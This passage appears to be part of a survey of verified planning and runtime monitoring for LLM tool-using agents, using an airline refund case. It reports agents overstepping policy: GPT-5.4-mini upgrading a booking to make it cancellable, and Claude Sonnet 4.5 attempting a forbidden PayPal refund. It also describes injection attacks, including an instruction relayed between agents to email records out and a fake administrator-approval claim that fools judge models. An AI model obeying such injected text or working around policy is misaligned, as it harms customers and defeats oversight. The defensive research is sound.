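The progress check proves that such a run cannot get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and the guards leaving it must cover all cases: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards in the cancellation plan cover all cases because the hours are either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", neither guard would have covered a booking exactly 24 hours old. The verifier also rejects any plan whose states form a cycle, so a run that follows the plan must end.

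The policy check finds the missing step. For the purposes of the proof, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls that each route through the plan would make, with their order, arguments and results. It also tracks which results contributed to each variable. It then tests every formula at every state where a run can end:

1. On the route to NOT_PERMITTED, the log contains no cancellation, so the "not flown" rule holds trivially.
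2. On the route to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no "not flown" checks.
3. The formula requires a matching check for that cancellation, and an empty list cannot supply one.
4. Dafny reports the failure, and the verifier rejects the plan.

No tool has run at this point, so R123 is unchanged. The planner receives an error message that identifies the broken rule and writes a new plan. The new plan needs both a call to the "not flown" tool and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the call returns true.

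The resulting proof covers every reservation, which no set of test cases could do, but it doesn't show that the plan helps the customer. A plan that looked up the reservation and then refused every request could pass all three checks, because it would never make a call that a rule restricts.

### From a verified plan to a run

A language model also carries out the plan, and may not follow it. *Soteria* has a strict mode that permits only the calls available at the plan's current state. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan does not include it. In guided mode, the model receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but can choose other calls. A monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

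Strict mode makes the order of calls depend only on the plan and the results that tools return, but it does not make the planner deterministic. Given the same request twice, the planner may write two different plans that both satisfy the rules, and a customer may be served under one and refused under the other.

In guided mode, the agent can also start without a fully verified plan. If the planner doesn't produce one within eight retries, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan. The harness warns the model about the rules the verifier could not prove and relies on the monitor to enforce them.

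### How well it worked

He and colleagues tested *Soteria* on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline part of τ²-Bench, 114 from its retail part, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and terminals. They wrote 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon. Four language models attempted the tasks with *Soteria*, with no safeguards, and with three existing safeguards, including the rule-based monitor AgentSpec. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without violating a formula.

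*Soteria* had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while no other method kept more than 93 per cent of its runs free of them. The monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so this result mainly shows that the enforcement code works. The success rates are more informative, since an agent could avoid all violations by doing nothing.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
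|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with no safeguards, rules ignored | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Success, best other method | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Success, *Soteria* | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task, no safeguards | $0.318 | $0.370 | $0.972 |
| Cost per task, *Soteria* | $0.796 | $0.640 | $0.431 |

Much of the gain in retail came from the guidance the plans gave. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human employee (23 tasks). It made the expected change to an order in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one, compared with 100 per cent when a plan named the call to make.

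Without safeguards, Opus completed 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks, but only 5 of them without breaking a rule. With *Soteria*, it completed fewer tasks (8), but all within the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent that wrote a perfect file and stopped there would fail.

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks, using two smaller models.

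| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations by itself, because the model could depart from it. The monitor reduced violations to zero. Sub-plans mainly made plans easier to verify. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without.

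The table does not show how a monitor would perform without a plan, but other evidence suggests that blocking alone can leave an agent unable to complete its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

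*Soteria*'s advantage over AgentSpec in task success may be small for weaker models. The main results come from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, *Soteria* succeeded in 50.8 per cent of tasks and AgentSpec in 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run of the 50 tasks, while *Soteria* had none.

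Planning is expensive in conversations because the system writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On the airline tasks, the system cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as running the same model without safeguards. With Opus, it cost about $0.90 per successful task, against $0.61 without safeguards. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which saved Opus enough wasted steps to more than halve the cost. AI companies have released stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the success rates and the advantage over simpler methods may now be different.

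### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Because *Soteria* replans during a conversation, text that arrives after the start can influence the plan, including text from an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model write the whole plan before it reads any such text.

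CaMeL builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no access to tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The program has three steps:

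1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in that email.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

If the email contains the sentence "forward all messages to this address", that sentence never reaches the privileged model, and the program has no step that forwards messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked account of this design, in which injected text cannot add calls to a fixed plan. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use that answer. In the example, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

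CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from an email, so it is untrusted, and a rule for the sending tool can reject untrusted recipients or ask the user to approve them. The tags can also miss the influence of untrusted data when a plan branches on it. Suppose the program sets the recipient to Alice and changes it to Bob only if the quarantined model reports that an email is urgent. An attacker can keep Alice as the recipient by making the email look ordinary, but her name has no untrusted tag because it comes from the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which CaMeL never marks a value as untrusted because the program did not take the relevant branch.

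Later tests by other researchers confirm that the design stops attacks but makes agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the competing defence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of the same 97 tasks in a different test with Claude Haiku 4.5. The completion rate evidently depends a great deal on the model and the set-up.

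*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divided among several others. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the rules about data, so the loss came from fixing the plan in advance. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any, which is possible only if the tool's description gives the exact format.

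The guarantee fails when one protected agent passes text to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The main agent included the summary, with that instruction, in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the records to that address.

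The fix was to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. All 949 attacks failed against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that attacks adapted to a model succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed ones.

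Planning in advance is hardest when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must anticipate pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for such events. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in any run. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still influence which branch a run took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could trigger the step written for real cookie notices and lead the agent to click through to a malicious site.

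CaMeL's rules examine one call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the Python program into a diagram of states and searches it for routes that break a rule. For a security team's agent, one rule is:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every route" and AF means "eventually, on every route", so any ticket the agent opens must later be resolved or escalated. No check on a single call can establish this. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one, but the researchers chose the rules to fall outside what CaMeL can check. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of 28 existing CaMeL rules in advance. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a file at that moment.

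CaMeLoT and *Soteria* simplify plans in different ways. CaMeLoT accepts loops but ignores the conditions on branches, treating each branch as possible at any time, so it could not prove that a plan cancels only bookings less than 24 hours old. *Soteria* keeps the conditions and can prove this, but it rejects loops.

### Certificates for whole traces

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes that any high-stakes action must first pass a check. The agent submits a trace of what it intends to do, with its evidence and approvals. A separate certifier issues a certificate, rejects the trace or refers it to a stronger reviewer, who may be human. The program that carries out actions accepts only certified traces. The traces that can run are therefore L_G ∩ L_cert, where L_G is the set of traces the agent can propose and L_cert is the set the certifier would approve.

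The safety theorem states that every trace that runs is permissible, because only certified traces run and every certified trace is permissible. The second premise assumes that the certifier never approves a trace that breaks the policy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting that assumption. A further condition is that the actual run must match the certified trace, or the system must stop, undo its work or ask for help before doing anything irreversible.

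This condition matters for the cancellation because the agent cannot know in advance whether the "not flown" check will return true. A certificate for a trace that assumes "true" does not cover what happens if the tool returns "false". *Soteria* uses a plan with a branch for each result. Liu Yanglet and colleagues would include conditions in the proposed trace and halt execution when a result does not meet them.

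The proposal would tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact trace, a time window and a set of conditions. If a customer agrees to a refund of 420 dollars to a card and the agent then changes the amount or the card, the old approval should no longer count. Riskier steps would also need more proof, with only logging for steps that have no outside effect and full authorisation for irreversible ones. The proposal is a framework without an experiment, so it gives no evidence of how many useful actions a real certifier would reject.

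### When the formulas differ from what people want

All these guarantees are relative to the written specification, which may not match what the user intends. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two conditions for a match. Let ⟦ψ⟧ be the set of behaviours that the formula ψ admits and ⟦η⟧ the set that the user intends. The formula is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, meaning it admits nothing unintended, and complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, meaning it excludes nothing intended. No program can test either condition automatically, because only the user knows what ⟦η⟧ contains.

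Several of the airline formulas printed in *Soteria* are unsound in this sense.

| Intended rule | What the printed formulas also allow |
|---|---|
| compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| insurance permits cancellation for health or weather | insurance permits cancellation for any reason |
| no upgrading a booking just to make it cancellable | upgrade to business class, look the booking up again, cancel it |

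The compensation formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened to the flight. A family of three whose flight was delayed could receive $300 instead of $150, and the run would count as free of violations. The limit on insurance appears in one of the paper's example plans, but the formula requires only that the customer has insurance.

In the tests, GPT-5.4-mini, running without safeguards, upgraded a customer to business class, which made the booking eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. However, one of the two cancellation formulas checks only whether an earlier lookup showed a business-class booking. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and made the "not flown" check could therefore cancel it without breaking either formula.

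The researchers themselves found other errors while auditing their results. They corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. These changes improved the published set, but the tests give little evidence of how safe an agent would be under a first draft. An airline that relied on auditing live runs would find such mistakes only after its agent had cancelled bookings.

The proofs also assume that the tool contracts are true. If the "not flown" tool reads a database that is an hour out of date, it may return "true" for a passenger who is already in the air. *Soteria* stops a run when a result contradicts the tool's postcondition, but a postcondition that allows either "true" or "false" cannot catch a wrong "true". The formula also doesn't limit how old the check can be, so a result from before a long wait for the customer's reply would still satisfy it.

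### Who writes the specifications

For *Soteria*, a language model drafted the contracts and formulas, and the researchers went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the draft. The policies were short and self-contained, and the people checking them were verification specialists. CaMeL instead requires its users to write security rules and keep them up to date. Willison is uneasy about this after two decades in application security, and notes that people who must approve too many actions start to approve everything.

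Having a model write the formulas saves labour, but errors can enter in the translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the original or misstate a condition, and that enforcement cannot recover an intention the formal policy leaves out. It recommends checking that at least one formal rule covers each relevant requirement. This check would catch a missing compensation rule, but not the faulty one above, because a formula for it exists.

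Estimates of how well models translate vary widely with the task. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although most were valid code. Their survey covers studies from 2022 onwards, so the figure may reflect older models. They also rate most of their main findings at the lowest level of certainty.

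Nikolaou and colleagues set an easier problem, in which the model read a user's request and filled in templates such as "B only after A", and ordinary code turned these into formulas. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of required state-changing actions in 85 of 97 tasks. Every formula was well formed, whereas GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that wrote formulas directly, produced a fully valid set for only 12 tasks. Templates prevent invented tool names and broken syntax, but not misreadings of the request. If the model that fills in the templates and the model that writes the plan misread the request in the same way, the plan will pass the check.

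## Runtime monitors and the rules they can enforce

A monitor can block a forbidden call even when the agent has departed from its plan or never had one. The check does not depend on why the model generated the call.

### Checking one call at a time

Suppose the agent has looked up R123 and now proposes a refund of 420 dollars. The monitor deals with the proposal in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before anything reaches the payment service.
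2. It adds the call to the trace so far, which now reads "lookup, refund".
3. It checks the extended trace against every rule.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.

A monitor can keep a short summary of what matters in the trace, as the one in *Soteria* does, instead of rereading the whole trace each time. An automaton is a machine that stores such a summary as a state and changes state as events arrive. Three states are enough for the rule "look up the booking before refunding it, and refund it at most once".

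| Current state | On a lookup | On a refund | On any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEW (not looked up) | go to READY | block | stay |
| READY (looked up, not refunded) | stay | go to PAID | stay |
| PAID (refunded) | stay | block | stay |

The monitor keeps a separate copy of the automaton for each reservation. Here is the copy for R123 on a good run and a bad one:

| Step | Good run | State after | Bad run | State after |
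|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up R123 | READY | look up R123 | READY |
| 2 | check "not flown" | READY | refund 420 dollars | PAID |
| 3 | cancel R123 | READY | look up R123 | PAID |
| 4 | refund 420 dollars | PAID | refund 420 dollars | blocked, still PAID |

The monitor stops the second refund in the bad run. It allows the first, even though the agent never cancelled the booking or checked whether the customer had flown, because this rule doesn't cover either step.

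The automaton moves to PAID as soon as it allows a refund. This prevents a duplicate refund if the acknowledgement gets lost, but it also blocks a retry if the payment service declines the card. A fourth state for "refund sent, answer unknown" would let the monitor return to READY after a definite refusal.

### Schneider's theorem

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a run and halt it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument rests on three facts about the monitor:

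- It sees one run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself.
- It cannot see the future, and the run might end at any moment. It therefore cannot let a run break the rule now in the hope that a later step will put things right.
- It has to halt a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must become visible at some definite point.

To put this formally, let P(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the rule, and let σ′ ≼ σ mean that σ′ is a beginning of σ. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define a safety property as one where, for every run σ:

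¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite σ′ ≼ σ such that ¬P(τ) for every τ that begins with σ′

In the bad run above, σ′ ends at the second refund. Nothing the agent does afterwards can turn two refunds into one. A liveness property is the opposite case, in which no finite run is beyond repair:

for every finite σ, there is a τ that begins with σ such that P(τ)

Many real rules combine safety and liveness properties. For example, given the rule "Look up the booking before refunding it, and eventually tell the customer", a monitor can enforce the lookup before the refund, which is a safety property, but not the eventual message to the customer, which is a liveness property.

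Schneider also found that if two monitors each check every call, they enforce both rules, so an airline can write many small rules instead of one large one.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor observes every relevant action. The second assumption is hard to meet when the agent has a shell. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, even obscure ones. A monitor that checks only the refund tool will miss a refund that the agent issues by running a script.

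### Telling the customer eventually, or within three steps

A monitor never has grounds to halt a run for breaking the rule that a customer must eventually be told about a refund. Suppose the agent issues the refund and then makes fifty, or even five thousand, other calls without sending a message. It could still send one on the next call, so the run has not yet broken the rule.

If the rule is instead "the customer is told within three steps of the refund", a run breaks it once three steps have followed the refund without a message to the customer. No continuation can repair that, so the bound has turned a liveness property into a safety property. The automaton needs a counter so that, after the refund, it can allow two other calls and then block everything except the message.

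Even so, the monitor does not guarantee that the customer hears anything. The agent may keep proposing blocked calls until it reaches its step limit, or the harness may crash. Either way, the run ends before the third step without breaking the rule. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller may still do nothing.

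*VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the skills that agents use, offers another way to bound a duty. It can require an agent to fulfill the duty before releasing a piece of work. The airline could similarly forbid the agent to open another customer's case until it has told the current customer about the refund.

Some bounded rules need more than a step counter. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, contrasts two rules for alarms. A simple logic of past events can express the rule that an alarm must fire within k steps, but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period needs a rule language that supports arithmetic.

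### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

A monitor can enforce a limit in steps but not one in minutes. Schneider noted this about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. They compare two rules, both of which are safety properties in the ordinary sense:

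| Rule | What breaks it | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| after a failure, no login for 3 time units | a login, which the monitor can block | yes |
| after a request, delivery within 3 time units | a tick of the clock, which it cannot block | no |

A monitor can generally enforce a rule only if it controls the event that would break the rule. An airline could use one to enforce "no refund to a card for 24 hours after the customer reports it stolen", because the refund is the agent's action. It could not use one to enforce "answer every customer within three minutes", because that rule is broken when time runs out, which the monitor can't control.

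The monitor also cannot control other people's actions. If a staff member cancels R123 by telephone, the monitor may detect the change in the booking system but cannot prevent it. It can still use that information, for example by blocking the agent's attempt to cancel the same booking.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. An edit automaton can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf, which lets it enforce some liveness rules.

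Suppose an agent must eventually message the customer after every refund. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor holds it back but reports it to the agent as done. When the agent writes the message, the monitor releases both. If the agent never writes the message, the refund never takes effect. Databases use the same method for transactions, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

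The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run that obeys such a rule must have infinitely many points at which everything so far is in order, so the monitor can always let through the actions it is holding at some later point. The rule "the agent must eventually release every seat it reserves" can fail this test. An agent that always reserves a new seat before it releases the last one may eventually release every seat, but after its first reservation it always holds at least one. A monitor that waits until the agent holds no seats would hold back the agent's actions forever.

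It is harder for a monitor to pretend that it has run an agent's tool call. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Refunds pose a similar problem. The agent needs to know whether the payment service accepted the refund before telling the customer, and if the monitor invents an acceptance, the agent's message may be false.

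*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. A gate that must decide on each call before it runs, and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule, can enforce only safety properties. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking the payment interferes with any run that would have included the confirmation. Letting the gate replace bad calls with acceptable ones does not increase the set of rules it can enforce.

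Text is easier to hold back than payments. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies suppression to a model's answer as it streams to the user, holding back any piece of text that would complete a forbidden pattern.

For the airline, insertion is probably more useful than suppression. If a run ends after a refund and the agent has not written to the customer, the harness can send a standard message. A limit on steps and time ensures that the run ends. The remaining risk is that the harness or the mail service fails, and no rule about the agent's behaviour can remove that risk.

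### Rules that compare several runs

Schneider's first condition, that each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, excludes an important family of rules. Suppose the airline decides that a customer's medical notes must not affect whether the agent grants a refund. The agent reads notes that mention a heart condition and then refuses the refund. The trace doesn't show whether the notes affected the decision, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the notes had been blank.

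| Run | Medical notes | Everything else | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | heart condition | the same | refused |
| B | blank | the same | granted |

Run A and run B could each come from a fair system or an unfair one, and the difference shows only when they are compared. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains that a violation generally involves a set of traces. *Hypercontracts* (2021) notes that at least two traces are needed to disprove non-interference, the standard rule that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. An airline can run such pairs on a copy of its system. With a language model, though, A and B may also differ by chance, so one pair proves little.

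Some hyperproperties are even harder to monitor, such as a rule that for every run there must be another that looks the same to an outsider but started from a harmless position. No finite set of observed runs can refute this rule, because the matching run might exist unobserved. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that monitoring rules of this form generally requires further knowledge of the system.

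In practice, a monitor enforces a stricter rule about single runs. For example, it can stop the agent from reading the medical notes, so they cannot affect the refund. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is another such rule, and it blocks even messages that have nothing to do with the file.

### Why a real run is easier to check than a program

A script might run an arbitrary program and then refund R123 a second time once that program finishes. To predict whether the second refund will happen, one must predict whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program, which makes the problem undecidable.

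A monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will finish. If the program never finishes, the script never requests the second refund. If it does finish, the monitor finds one refund already in the trace and blocks the next. *Soteria*'s verifier does have to predict this, so it accepts only plans without loops.

Each check by the monitor must finish, and Basin and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an enforceable rule. A rule such as "allow a command only if the program it starts will eventually stop" would not meet the condition, because the monitor would have to solve Turing's halting problem to check it.

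Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. For counters that only go up, such as those behind spending caps and per-recipient quotas, Ray gives a restricted rule language in which a program can always answer this question.

A monitor that waits for the actual call may detect a problem only after the agent has done something it cannot undo. For example, it might block a forbidden refund after the agent has already cancelled the booking. Dantas and colleagues judge that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains among the methods they survey, but describe the monitors' guarantees as covering one step or a short horizon.

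### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing monitor rules. An airline's rule could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_over_500
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the check is a condition written as an ordinary Python function. If the condition is true, the harness carries out the enforcement. It can stop the run, ask the user, perform a substitute action, or return the problem to the model for another attempt, and only the last depends on the model's judgement.

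Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. The first used 750 requests for risky code, in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 per cent. The paper gives a figure of over 90 per cent, which fits if two categories are excluded in which the agent did not write the flawed code described in the request. The researchers then examined the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

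In the second setting, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the category of danger. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In the third setting, rules taken from earlier work kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios. The researchers knew the categories of danger when they wrote the rules for the code agent, so the test of that agent is better evidence that the language can express known risks than that its rules will catch new ones.

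They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the robot, they report a precision of 95.56 per cent (the share of flagged cases that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96 per cent (the share of dangerous cases that the rules flagged). By these definitions, the rules missed about 29 of every 100 dangerous cases. But they also describe 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would be the recall, so both figures need some caution.

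One of the model's rules did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Another banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The model's rules for the code agent caught 87.26 per cent of risky programs, but some protected only the files named in the examples and left similar ones exposed. In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

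Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run. Asking a user or a model takes far longer than checking the conditions.

### Agent-C

AgentSpec checks a call after the model has written it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls during generation. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type as the model writes the call, then checks the ordering rules once the call is complete. If the call would break an ordering rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the tool's name and has the model generate a different call. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not fully expose. For their models, Agent-C instead discards the whole response and prompts again.

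Agent-C's rules take forms such as "Before" and "After". A "Before" rule can require the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and can require that the order belong to that customer. Rules can depend on the shop's database as well as the trace. In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human employee.

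To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. The solver searches for a continuation of the run that would satisfy all the rules. If it doesn't find one, Agent-C rejects the call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that passes keeps the trace compliant, meaning that some continuation could still satisfy all the rules.

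This guarantee does not ensure that the agent fulfills an "after" rule, such as a requirement to close a file after opening it. A trace with an open file is still compliant, because the agent could close it later. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C records an error ending but does not make the agent close it, as one would expect from Schneider's theorem.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a second language model that checks each call against the policy. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent and took the tasks from τ-bench. The last column covers 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, each run three times.

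| Safeguard | Retail: within policy | Retail: success | Airline: within policy | Airline: success | Harm, malicious customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 13.7% |

Agent-C's perfect scores for staying within policy mostly confirm that its enforcement code works, as with *Soteria*. Its advantage over AgentSpec is less certain, because Agent-C's researchers wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's score depends on how good those rules are. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's success rate (the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy) was slightly higher.

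Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old, kept to the retail policy in 93 per cent of tasks without any safeguard, and Agent-C raised its success rate from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. Agent-C made a much larger difference when customers were malicious, reducing the share of retail tasks in which the model did what the customer wanted from 29 per cent without a safeguard to zero.

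With the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, backtracking cut the generated tokens Agent-C discarded to an average of 18 per model call, compared with 257 when it had to prompt again. On Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of Agent-C rules from the retail policy. Qwen3-8B did exactly as well with these rules as with the hand-written ones, a much better result than o1 achieved for the robot. The retail task was easier, though, because a written policy already states its rules, while a robot's rules have to anticipate unusual situations, such as a kettle containing wine.

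### Fixed rules and model judges

In this comparison, DynaGuard blocked so much legitimate work that the retail success rate fell to 9.6 per cent, yet it still let malicious customers cause harm in 10 of 51 runs, compared with 7 with no safeguard. That difference is too small to show that DynaGuard increased harm. DynaGuard is a small model (8 billion parameters), and a stronger judge might do much better.

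Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. A judge gives each instruction a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but stops more legitimate work. When Ray calibrated one judge, Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10 per cent of attacks, it blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary tasks. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything, because Ray's method cannot certify so low a rate from half of the 35 attacks, however good the judge is.

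In live tests, a strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. It also blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. Blocking can change what the agent tries next. When Ray repeated 389 tasks with and without this judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it.

An attacker can write text aimed at the judge. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of attacks they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The automaton for R123 would block a second refund with or without such a claim.

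Fixed rules are limited by what the trace records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

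Because the recorded runs contained no data on approvals, the rules treated every payment as unapproved and did no better than a list of dangerous words. Kekatos and colleagues consider this performance good enough to select runs for human review, but not to block calls.

Attackers can also write to the trace, because it includes the web pages and emails the agent reads. A rule might allow a payment only if the payee's details came from a trusted source. One planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them stopped the attack without increasing false alarms.

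Some rules concern the meaning of text, which structural checks of this kind cannot judge. Ray's example is a rule that an assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the address against the list exactly, but deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgement. The monitor can ask a model, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the model's answers. Or it can block every email to an address that isn't on the list, whatever the content, which also stops harmless emails unless a person approves them.

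## Why language models give varying outputs and what fixing that achieves

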